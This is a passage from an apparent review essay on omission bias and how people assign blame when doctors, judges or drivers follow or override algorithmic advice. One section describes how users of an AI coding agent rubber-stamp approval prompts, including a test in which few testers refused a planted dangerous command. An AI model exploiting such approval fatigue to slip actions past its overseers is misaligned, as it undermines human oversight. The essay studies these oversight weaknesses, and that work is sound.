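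Jurors may also have had good reasons to care about convention. A treatment that most doctors use has a track record, so choosing it looks more careful even if it turns out to be wrong for this patient. Jurors who excused the conventional treatment may also have been applying the law. Prentice and Koehler gave them instructions modeled on those in real malpractice cases, and report that in American malpractice law a doctor who followed professional custom had generally met the standard of care. But the medical rule did not apply to the adviser, so it doesn't explain that case.

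These results may be consistent with Baron and Ritov's 2004 reply, in which they found a small normality bias and a separate omission bias. In their view, how directly someone causes the harm matters most. The doctor who switches the cancer treatment and the one who keeps it both prescribe the treatment on which the patient dies. If directness drives the omission bias, the two should receive similar blame, and they did. Jamison and colleagues did find a gap in blame in the tennis and witness stories, where silence leads to harm only indirectly.

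In the blood thinner case, this explanation is a problem for the reclassification hypothesis. A bleed comes directly from the drug and a clot comes from the illness, and advice to treat changes neither fact. The advice could make giving the drug more normal, but if people respond mainly to directness, most of the omission bias would remain.

Norms can also affect what people see as a cause. If two people take the last two pens from a cup and only one of them is breaking a rule, people tend to see the rule-breaker as more of a cause of the shortage, although both made the same movement. The same is true of omissions. If Bob promised to water some plants and didn't, people are more likely to say that he caused their death than to say the same of a neighbor who didn't water them either. A doctor who breaks a firm rule by withholding a drug might therefore seem more of a cause of the clot than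 one who withholds it where no rule exists.

Norms also seem to guide punishment when real money is at stake. In one laboratory game, 210 players took turns in different roles. A player could press a red button to gain 40 units of money, which cost a victim 120. Other players could then pay 40 to press a green button and undo the harm. If the victim ended up worse off, a bystander could propose fines, which the victim could accept or reject. A substantial minority punished players who had pressed red more than players who had failed to press green. But those who thought it equally fair to punish either were especially likely to punish both. This is a correlation, and players may have adjusted their views of fairness to match what they had just done.

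The game concerns what people ought to do, whereas the juror experiments mostly concern what they usually do. The two often coincide, but the difference matters when the norm comes from an algorithm.

### Whether advice changes what is normal

Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, distinguish three ways in which conduct can be normal. It can match what the person has done before, what the situation leads others to expect, or what people in the group generally do. Research on regret suggests that these have separate, additive effects. When an algorithm recommends treatment, the recommendation doesn't change the doctor's past habits or what other doctors generally do, at least at first. If it makes treatment normal, it probably does so by changing what others expect in this case.

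Expectations can shift the baseline away from inaction. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and others in which a decision followed an earlier loss. People usually attribute more regret to someone who failed by acting than to someone who failed by doing nothing. After a loss, when one would expect a person to try something different, this difference shrank or reversed. Advice to treat a patient might have a similar effect, since the doctor learns of a problem and a suggested remedy. But unlike a loss, which people recognize as bad news without help, an algorithm's advice matters only to those who take it seriously.

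In the Nashville trial, where the teams declined most advice to treat, a doctor who followed it did what was recommended but not what most colleagues did. Prentice and Koehler suspect that jurors also distinguish between what is recommended and what is common. They guess that an expert who says "I would recommend this treatment" would persuade jurors less than one who says that most physicians would recommend it, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a recommendation from a new algorithm may carry little weight as a norm until doctors routinely follow it.

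A short description can make an algorithm seem normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 participants in total. (This is Derek Koehler, not the Jonathan Koehler of the juror experiments.) In the first study, a college screens applicants with either a human admissions officer or an algorithm. The description presents one of them as conventional by saying that the college has used it for ten years, that about 85% of colleges use the same method, and that the system depends on it. Either the officer or the algorithm is then tested on the files of 100 former students and fails to identify 16 of the 30 who never graduated.

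Participants judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human errors when they had read that humans conventionally did the job, but this gap shrank or disappeared when they had read that algorithms did. The effect was especially strong when participants recommended a method for the future, and some results showed a bias against the human. The second study, about quality control for loudspeakers, used the same kind of description.

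Tariq and colleagues suggest that people treat an error by the conventional decision-maker somewhat like an error of inaction, because it would have made the decision anyway. Choosing the unconventional one then resembles an action. This is close to the reclassification hypothesis, but the studies didn't test it. Participants rated how serious the error was, how much concern it justified, whether to keep the officer or algorithm that had made it, and which method to use next. They didn't say whether anyone had acted or failed to act. They may also have been lenient toward the conventional method simply because it had lasted ten years and would be hard to replace.

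Most importantly, nobody in these studies follows advice. The officer or the algorithm makes the decision alone, and participants judge whichever one erred. Following an algorithm in common use might protect a doctor from blame, because the doctor did what everyone does. People might equally forgive the algorithm and blame the doctor for not catching the mistake. Testing these possibilities requires experiments in which jurors judge a doctor who has accepted or rejected an AI's advice.

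### A model of recommendation-dependent preferences

Advice can change a decision by giving the doctor information about the patient or by attaching a penalty, called the deviation cost, to choosing one of the options. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a mathematical model that separates these two effects.

In their notation, the state of the world Y is good or bad, the action A is safe or risky, and the recommendation R is also safe or risky. The safe action is right in the bad state, and the risky action is right in the good state. For the blood thinner, the bad state would be that the patient will have a clot without the drug, so treating is the "safe" action and withholding the drug is the "risky" one. These names fit a diagnostic test, one of their examples, better than they fit a drug that can kill.

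| Mistake | Ordinary cost | Extra cost to a doctor who overrode advice |
|---|---|---|
| Treating when no clot was coming | c_I | Δ_I |
| Withholding when a clot was coming | c_II | Δ_II |

Correct decisions incur no loss. The ordinary loss, ℓ(Y, A), depends only on the state and the action. The doctor's loss, ℓ*(Y, A, R), also depends on the recommendation, because it includes the extra loss from a mistake that went against advice. The designer of the algorithm, called the principal in the model, cares only about the ordinary loss.

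Let p be the doctor's estimate of the probability of a clot, *after* taking account of any information in the advice. Without extra costs, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I, since it is a mistake only if no clot was coming. Withholding has an expected cost of p × c_II. The two are equal at

p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II),

so the doctor treats when p is above this threshold. After advice to treat, a missed clot costs the doctor Δ_II more, and the threshold falls to c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II). After advice to withhold, an unnecessary treatment costs Δ_I more, and the threshold rises to (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I). In both cases the doctor becomes more likely to follow the advice.

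One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples shows how information and the deviation cost both affect a doctor's decision. The doctor and the algorithm each have a private score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the patient gets a clot if the scores add up to at least 1. Suppose that treating a patient who has no clot and missing a clot each cost 1. Without advice, the doctor treats if their own score is above 0.5. If the algorithm advises treatment whenever its score is above 0.5, a doctor who uses that advice only as information treats from 0.25 upward, because the algorithm's score must be above 0.5. If missing a clot against advice costs an extra 1, the doctor treats from about 0.17. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 improves decisions, but lowering it further to 0.17 makes them worse for patients, because the doctor then ignores some of the information in their own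 score.

In the model, advice can be worse than no advice if the doctor faces a large enough penalty for departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that an algorithm should sometimes give a neutral answer or withhold its assessment when its prediction is uncertain, so that the doctor has no recommendation to depart from.

They offer two reasons why a deviation cost might exist. The first is institutional, since a mistake made against advice may lead to an audit or a lawsuit. This pressure may be uneven, because a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is less likely to be sued than one who skips a necessary test. The second is psychological. The doctor treats the recommendation as a baseline and compares each outcome with what would have happened by following it, so overriding it wrongly is a loss and overriding it rightly is a gain. If losses count λ times as much as equal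 gains, the extra costs are Δ_I = (λ − 1)c_I and Δ_II = (λ − 1)c_II. With λ = 2, for example, a mistake made against advice feels twice as bad as the same mistake made by following it.

The psychological account is close to the idea that following a recommendation is the new "doing nothing", but the model *assumes* that the recommendation becomes the baseline. As related evidence, McLaughlin and Spiess cite studies in which people followed an algorithm more when they saw its advice before forming their own view, and an analysis of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. The studies on timing could reflect anchoring, where an early suggestion pulls a person's estimate toward it. Anchoring would change the estimate p but not the threshold.

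### An illustration with two costs

As an invented example, suppose a wrong treatment and a missed one each carry a loss of 1, so the doctor treats when the probability of a clot is above 0.5. Suppose overriding the algorithm adds a penalty of 0.2, whether or not the override is a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a flat penalty like this as an extension of their model, and it would fit a hospital that makes doctors justify every override. The threshold for treating becomes (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4 when the algorithm advises treatment and (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6 when it advises withholding. If the penalty applied only to overrides that proved wrong, as in the main model, the thresholds would be about 0.455 and 0.545.

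This doctor has no omission bias. To add one, suppose giving the drug carries an extra penalty of 0.1 for the doctor, whatever the algorithm advises, perhaps because the doctor dreads causing a bleed. The table shows how probable a clot must be for the doctor to treat.

| Costs the doctor feels | No advice | Algorithm advises treating | Algorithm advises withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
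| Harm, plus 0.2 for overriding | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Harm, plus 0.1 for giving the drug | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Harm, plus both extra costs | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

When the doctor with both costs is advised to treat, giving the drug has an expected cost of (1 − p) + 0.1 and withholding it has an expected cost of p + 0.2. These are equal at p = 0.45. If the patient's probability of a clot is 0.5, this doctor withholds the drug without advice and gives it on advice, even if the advice contains no new information. Giving the drug still carries the cost of 0.1, but refusing the advice now carries a larger cost of 0.2, so an observer could be wrong to conclude from the change that giving the drug had come to feel like doing nothing.

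Under complete reclassification, the 0.1 would attach to overriding the advice instead of to giving the drug, because overriding would now be the action. No separate deviation cost would be needed. The thresholds would be 0.45 after advice to treat and 0.55 after advice to withhold. Researchers who used only advice to treat could not distinguish this doctor from the one with both costs, since both treat above 0.45. After advice to withhold, however, the doctor with both costs treats only above 0.65. To detect reclassification in decisions, researchers therefore need to use both kinds of advice and hold the doctor's estimate of the risk constant.

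The same doctor can thus be reluctant both to act and to override a recommendation. Both reluctances favor withholding treatment when the advice is to withhold, but they oppose each other when the advice is to treat. With these numbers, the threshold after advice to treat is 0.5 plus half the difference between the cost of acting and the deviation cost. If the deviation cost were only 0.05, the threshold would be 0.525, and the doctor would still lean toward inaction, though less than without advice. At 0.1, the two costs would cancel out and the doctor would decide exactly as the patient's interests require. Advice to treat makes the doctor lean toward treatment only if the deviation cost is larger than the cost of acting.

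## Whether accepting takes a click or only silence

In the last example, giving the drug is slightly harder for the doctor than not giving it, because giving it means ordering it. Software could remove that step by sending the order to the pharmacy at a set time unless the doctor cancels it. A doctor who agrees with the software and a doctor who never looks at it would then both do nothing.

Engineers have distinguished such arrangements for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The aviation safety site SKYbrary carries a later wording for air traffic control, in which the computer recommends one way to do the task at level 4. At level 5, an approval system, it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6, an objection system, it gives the human a limited time to veto the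 recommendation before going ahead.

### The blood thinner under both systems

Suppose the algorithm recommends at noon that a patient start the blood thinner at six. In an approval system, the patient gets the drug only if the doctor clicks "accept". In an objection system, the order goes through at six unless the doctor clicks "cancel". Either system could also handle advice to stop a drug the patient already takes. The table shows what happens if the doctor stays silent.

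| Advice | System | Result of the doctor's silence | Stance toward the advice | Harm that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the drug | Approval | No drug | Overrides | Clot |
| Start the drug | Objection | Drug starts | Follows | Bleed |
| Stop the drug | Approval | Drug continues | Overrides | Bleed |
| Stop the drug | Objection | Drug ends | Follows | Clot |

When the advice is to change something, following is an omission in the physical sense only in an objection system. (If the patient takes no blood thinner and the algorithm advises against one, there is nothing to carry out, and silence leaves the patient without the drug in either system.)

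In an objection system, the two meanings of "doing nothing" therefore no longer conflict, because a doctor who lets the order through neither moves nor departs from the advice. If the patient bleeds, the doctor's part is also indirect, since the program placed the order and the doctor failed to stop it. Canceling the order resembles moving the rock from the path of the car with faulty brakes, because the illness does the harm but the doctor has removed the treatment that might have prevented it. Most of Spranca and colleagues' subjects thought moving the rock was worse than failing to stop the car. If people judge doctors similarly, they should blame a doctor who wrongly cancels more than one who wrongly stays silent.

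This is ordinary omission bias and needs no reclassification. It appears because the software's designer has changed which response requires an action.

### Letting the clock run out

An online game with 225 players resembles an objection system. One player, the owner, received a dollar. Another, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If the taker did neither, a program called Auto-transfer destroyed 15 cents and gave the taker the remaining 85, which left the owner with nothing. Both players therefore ended up with less than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

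When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the clock run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, at no cost to themselves, 51% of takers let it run out. Third players deducted an average of 14.4 cents for running out the clock and 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents, even though running out the clock hurt the owner more. After punishment, takers who waited kept about 71 cents, compared with about 69 for those who took the 90.

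The researchers then ran a version in which takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing that option. Third players now deducted 29.9 cents for choosing it, almost the maximum, and 18.7 cents for taking 90. A second experiment, which also let takers split the dollar evenly, produced the same pattern. The share of takers who let the clock run out rose from 21% to 49% when third players could punish them. Third players again punished the 85-cent outcome less than taking 90 cents if the taker had let the clock run out, and more if the taker had chosen it.

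The experiments were small, with about 40 third players in each. Third players were more lenient toward silence, and takers used silence more when they could be punished. The researchers conclude that people choose omissions partly to avoid condemnation. If so, a doctor who worries about blame has a reason to stay silent when a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, even if the doctor feels no less responsible for the result.

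Unlike in the hospital, auto-transfer in the game gave no advice, and the taker profited from the harm. Third players may also have thought that some takers were just slow, since the amounts appeared only when the 15 seconds began. A hospital may likewise be unsure whether a silent doctor agreed with the order or missed the message.

Owners judged running out the clock about as harshly as taking the 90 cents. On a scale of wrongness from 1 to 7, their average ratings were 4.4 and 4.6, a difference that could easily be chance. Third players rated running out the clock 4.3 and taking the money 5.5. If patients react as owners did, a doctor's silence will help the doctor more with colleagues and jurors than with the patient who bled.

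### What a recorded click proves

Third parties may judge silence more leniently because omissions usually leave little material evidence, as *The omission effect in moral cognition* proposes. Without evidence, other people are less likely to support an accusation, and making one without their support can harm the accuser. The experiment with the useless button supports this explanation, since the usual leniency disappeared once pressing the button had proved that the character chose not to help.

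An approval system produces this kind of evidence routinely, because its log records who clicked "accept" and when. An objection system can produce it too, if the software asks the doctor to click "seen" on each pending order. The order goes ahead with or without the click, but the click proves that the doctor knew about the order and let it pass. A recorded "accept" or "seen" may therefore remove the protection that an omission usually gives.

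That is an inference, and the result could be different in a hospital. The character in the experiment abandoned someone they could have saved, so evidence that they had chosen to do so counted against them. A doctor's click is evidence of a decision that may have been sensible at the time. If the log also shows that the doctor first spent four minutes reading the patient's chart, the record might even help the doctor.

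Kordes-de Vaal suggested in 1996 that people judge omissions leniently because they are unsure what the person intended. The paper's title describes omissions as "perceived as nondecisions". On this view, a log matters because it shows that an apparent nondecision was a decision. Uncertainty about intentions can't fully explain omission bias, since some of Spranca and colleagues' subjects showed the bias even when they saw the intentions as equal. It also explains blame better than it explains people's own choices, because people usually know their own intentions.

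Blame and felt responsibility could therefore differ in an objection system. A doctor who reads the message, agrees, and lets the six o'clock deadline pass has made a decision and knows it. Another doctor may never have opened the message. Nobody else can tell the two cases apart unless the software records more than the result.

### How people approve the steps of AI agents

A logged click is weaker evidence of a decision than it seems. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Originally, it asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue," in which they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

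Most commands are harmless, so users might approve nearly all of them even if they read each one. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Some of the difference is because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command, but users probably also read plans more carefully.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

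The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than users whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. Low stakes might explain the poor overall rate, but they don't readily explain why testers caught fewer commands as a session went on.

Someone who approves a sixtieth prompt without reading it has performed a physical act and left a record of it, so the approval is a commission by both tests. Yet that person may have decided hardly more than someone who let a deadline pass. A doctor who signs a long list of orders unread is in the same position, and anyone who later reads the log could mistake a habitual approval for a considered one.

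Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run by default without asking the user to approve each step. An automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the program returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. This is closer to an objection system, in which actions proceed unless someone objects, but software rather than the user does most of the blocking.

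Many users had already moved to automatic approval themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions between people and the company's agents. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the program in about 9% of turns, up from about 5% for new users.

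The two trends fit together because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, while a user whose steps run automatically objects by interrupting. As users gain experience, they more often follow the agent by leaving it alone and override it by acting. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the program more from the start. The usage figures don't measure whether users feel less responsible for a step they let pass than for one they approved with a click.

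### Omission errors and commission errors

Researchers who study automation also speak of omissions and commissions, but in a different sense. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) give the definitions, which come from 1990s work on pilots, in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on automated cues despite contrary evidence. Someone makes a commission error by actively following a wrong cue when other available information contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no prompt, although other evidence showed that action was necessary. For example, a pilot may fail to correct a drift in altitude shown on the altimeter because no alarm sounds.

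In the classic 1992 experiment on commission errors, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Although their instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

Psychologists and automation researchers both call shutting down an engine a commission, but they differ on other cases. Psychologists classify an error by what the person did, while automation researchers classify it mainly by whether the machine gave a cue.

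| What the algorithm did | What the doctor did | In research on omission bias | In research on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly advised treatment | Ordered the drug | Commission | Commission error |
| Wrongly advised withholding | Gave nothing | Omission | Commission error |
| Failed to flag a patient who needed the drug | Gave nothing | Omission | Omission error |
| Placed a wrong order that the doctor could cancel | Let it go through | Omission | Unclear |

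The last case is unclear because the doctor followed a wrong cue, but only passively. A study that reports many commission errors may therefore include people who did nothing.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias, and the difference matters for blame. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without consulting evidence they could easily have checked, which resembles negligence. In strong automation bias, they know of the contrary evidence and defer to the system anyway. We can't tell which occurred from whether someone accepted the recommendation with a quick click or by letting a deadline pass. A doctor who accepted a wrong order may have skipped the chart, or may have read it and trusted the algorithm more.

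### The driver on standby

A person who supervises a self-driving car is in an objection system, since the car keeps its course unless the person steps in. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a main driver keeps the car in its lane while a standby driver watches for mistakes. Either driver may be a human or a machine. In one case, the lane is clear, but the standby driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, a pedestrian is in the lane and the standby driver fails to swerve. When the machine is driving, a human on standby overrides it by swerving and follows it by doing nothing.

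An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the average ratings for each case. The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Human under judgment | Wrongly swerves | Fails to swerve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On standby, machine driving (Study 1) | 86.9 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| On standby, another human driving (Study 1) | 84.2 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
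| On standby, machine driving (Study 2) | 83.1 | 70.2 | 12.8 |
| Driving alone in an ordinary car (Study 2) | 84.5 | 75.7 | 8.8 |

Participants blamed the human less for silently following the machine than for wrongly overriding it. Reclassification predicts this, but so does ordinary omission bias, because overriding the machine also means turning the wheel. The other rows help separate the two explanations, because most of the gap remains when another human is driving or when no one else is. The gap is about four points wider in each study when a machine is in charge. That could be a small extra penalty for overriding a machine, but the researchers didn't test for one, and a difference this size could be chance in either study.

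The comparison with the lone driver has another problem. When the standby human fails to swerve, participants can spread the blame because the machine has also made a mistake, but when the human wrongly swerves, only the human has made one. The comparison with a human main driver avoids this problem, since that driver also makes the mistake of staying in the lane.

Not intervening protected the standby driver only a little. A rating above 70 is high for someone who did nothing, probably because the stories state that the standby driver is there to catch mistakes, so participants expected action. A hospital creates a similar expectation when it assigns a doctor to check pending orders.

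The main result of the 2020 paper is that when both human and machine made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The difference was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 when participants read a mock newspaper article, and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. The direction was consistent, but the size depended heavily on the story and the sample.

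Later work casts doubt even on the direction of the effect. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a mock-juror study from 2026, cites an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In their third study, participants who blamed one agent more blamed the other less. When a doctor and an algorithm both get an order wrong, the doctor can't count on people to blame the algorithm instead.

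People also seem to demand action from drivers who have little chance to act. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) gave 250 participants stories in which a car suddenly signals its driver to take over and the driver fails to do so. In some versions the driver has been reading the news on the car's screen or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants recognized that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones. They blamed the daydreamer about as much as the reader, and in every version held the driver far more responsible than the car or its maker. In these stories, though, a driver who does nothing is failing to follow the car's request.

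Merely having a way to object may increase blame. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024), observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistake when they could in theory have taken control, even if they had no time to do so. In the experiments, this was partly because observers more readily imagined the person acting differently. A hospital that adds a "cancel" button to automatic orders might therefore expose its doctors to more blame for staying silent, even if an order goes through before anyone could reasonably have read it.

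## Omission, justification or excuse: why following may feel lighter

Suppose a doctor gives a blood thinner on an algorithm's advice, the patient bleeds, and the doctor feels less responsible than after giving the same drug unprompted. The doctor may feel that following the advice wasn't an action, think that the advice was a good reason to treat, or think that whoever produced the advice shares the fault. Only the first explanation would support the reclassification hypothesis.

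### Three explanations and what each predicts

According to the omission explanation, the doctor feels they merely let the recommended treatment go ahead, and would hesitate to agree with the statement "I caused the bleed".

According to the justification explanation, the doctor accepts that they acted and caused the bleed, but believes giving the drug was the right choice at the time because the advice was evidence that the patient needed it.

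On the excuse explanation, the doctor accepts having acted, and perhaps having chosen wrongly, but thinks the algorithm, its maker or the hospital is partly at fault. The law similarly treats injuring an attacker in self-defense as justified and committing a crime under threat as excused.

The explanations can be true together. *Diffused responsibility*, an ethics paper, describes a hypothetical clinician who disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before. That record is a justification, and the clinician would be adding an excuse by saying that the developers should have caught the error.

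The algorithm's accuracy matters most for justification. Suppose a doctor thinks treating and not treating are equally likely to be right. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, whichever option is correct, its advice to treat raises the probability that treatment is right to 90%. An algorithm that is right 60% of the time raises it to 60%, and a coin flip leaves it at 50%.

The table shows how responsible a doctor who follows advice should feel if only one explanation were at work.

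| What changes | Omission | Justification | Excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is more accurate | No difference | Less responsible | Unclear |
| The doctor knows the advice is random | Still less responsible than without advice | As responsible as without advice | Perhaps slightly less responsible than without advice |
| A person gives the advice instead of a machine | No difference | No difference if both are equally accurate | Less responsible, if machines seem less capable of fault |
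| Following requires a click | More responsible | No difference | No difference |
| The outcome is good | Takes less credit too | Takes full credit | Takes full credit, since there is no fault to share |

It is unclear whether a more accurate algorithm makes a better excuse. More of the blame for a bad outcome can be placed on a poor algorithm, but a doctor who relied on one also looks more careless. Random advice is a better test of justification than of excuse, because someone who wants to avoid blame may be willing to blame a coin flip.

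### Advice that everyone knows is random

Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald (2024), in *Beyond social influence*, gave people this kind of advice. In two online experiments with 1,280 participants, "deciders" made choices that affected their own payoff, another person's, or both. In one choice, they could keep 100 units and give 40 to someone else, or keep 80 and give 55. Other choices involved splitting money between two strangers or picking one of two lotteries. Some deciders saw a recommendation based on what earlier participants had chosen. Others saw one from a program that they knew was equally likely to recommend either option.

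In the tasks about sharing money, random and social recommendations both mostly moved choices by about 5 to 10 percentage points toward the recommended option. Without advice, 91% of deciders chose the safer lottery, and a recommendation for the riskier one lowered that share by 6 to 11 points. The effects of random and social advice were statistically indistinguishable in every comparison except the split between two strangers, where a social recommendation of the fairer option worked better than a random one.

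A random recommendation contains no evidence, so justification can't explain why people followed it. However, these choices were matters of taste, with no correct answer. Evidence probably matters more in a doctor's choices, where some answers are better than others.

Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues also considered whether people follow recommendations to deflect responsibility. If so, they should follow advice to be selfish, which gives them an excuse for taking more money, and ignore advice to be fair, because they need no excuse for being fair. But in the first two experiments, random advice to be fair made deciders fairer, while random advice to be selfish had no significant effect.

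A third study, with 481 deciders, used fewer problems with larger differences between the options. Deciders followed advice to be selfish, whether random or social, but advice to be fair had no significant effect. We would expect this if people were deflecting responsibility, but it is weak evidence that they were, because the earlier experiments showed the reverse.

The results don't fit the omission explanation well either. If following advice feels like doing nothing, random advice to be selfish should make selfishness easier, and random advice to be fair should make it harder, because taking the larger sum would then mean overriding the advice. None of the three experiments found both effects with random advice.

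The third study also tested whether seeing a suggestion as a recommendation matters. Some participants saw the program highlight an option at random, without the word "recommend". In the games that traded off the decider's money against someone else's, randomly highlighting the selfish option had no significant effect, while randomly recommending it had a significantly stronger effect than highlighting it. Simple anchoring can't easily account for that difference. Participants may have felt some obligation to follow a recommendation, or found it easier to use as an excuse.

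Another group of participants judged the selfish choice more appropriate when a recommendation had favored it, and the fair choice less appropriate when a recommendation had favored it. A recommendation thus seems to reduce both others' disapproval of a selfish choice and the credit they give for a fair one. But nobody asked the deciders how responsible they felt, so any deflection of responsibility is inferred from their choices.

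### Human and machine advisers

In Leib and colleagues' experiment on sharing money with a charity, the observers who could punish decision-makers also divided responsibility between each decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 (entirely the decision-maker's) to 100 (entirely the adviser's).

The advice came from 51 people, who could earn a bonus if a decision-maker followed it, or from the language model GPT-4, which received comparable instructions. Observers knew how the advice had been produced and what it recommended but didn't read it.

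| Decision-maker's choice, on advice | Adviser's share of responsibility, human | Adviser's share of responsibility, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, as advised | 37.8 | 35.7 |
| Generous, as advised | 37.5 | 35.0 |

Observers assigned human advisers a larger share, as the excuse explanation predicts, but only by two or three points. A human adviser's share fell to about 16 when someone ignored the adviser's generous advice and acted selfishly.

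There was no such gap in punishment. Among people who had followed selfish advice, the 95% confidence interval excludes a difference in punishment of more than about a third of a point, on a scale that runs to 20, between those advised by a human and those advised by an AI. If human advisers provide a better excuse, it did not affect how much observers were willing to pay to punish.

Leib and colleagues suggest that the responsibility scale may have led observers to treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide, whereas the punishment task concerned only the decision-maker. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) uses a similar slider for two teammates who assess loan applications. On these scales, one party's share can fall only if the other's rises, so participants can't rate both as fully responsible.

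The results for generous choices are harder to explain purely as an excuse, because there was no fault to excuse. Observers still gave the adviser nearly the same share of responsibility as for selfish choices. They apparently thought that advice made a choice less the decision-maker's own, whether the choice was generous or selfish. The omission explanation predicts this, but so does the ordinary idea that an adviser contributes to a decision.

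Observers also spent slightly more to punish generous people who had ignored a human's selfish advice (2.24 points) than generous people who had received no advice (1.92). This looks like a small penalty for deviating from advice, even though ignoring it had benefited the charity.

These are judgments about other people. For people's own sense of responsibility, Leib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people felt the same level of shared responsibility whether a human or an AI had advised them. This doesn't support the prediction that a human adviser provides a better excuse. They also cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. People may therefore expect a human adviser to provide a better excuse, yet feel just as responsible after following one as they would after following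 an AI.

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* comes closer to showing people using an AI as an excuse. Participants could involve an AI in deciding how much money to transfer to someone else. Those who involved it transferred less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. But the people who involved the AI may already have wanted to keep more money. Delegating a decision to a machine also differs from following its advice, because it leaves the person with less to do.

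### What changed for bail judges in Kentucky

Advice usually comes with the prediction behind it, so it is hard to tell which changes a decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a case where they came separately. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but risk was still calculated the same way. Judges could still require money if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

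Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before they received this recommendation. Even so, release without money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. This suggests that recommendations affect decisions through more than the predictions they contain.

Albright also compared defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate risk (a score of 13 out of 24) and high risk (14). After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the risk label changed at the cutoff and defendants just above it more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

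The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To correct for this, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. At the higher cutoff, the label could therefore account for at most 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points. Judges who had only just started considering the risk level could have added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Just above the cutoff, 16% of defendants were released without money bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

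A simpler check had a similar result. For people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors, a "low risk" label adds almost nothing to what a judge already knows. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

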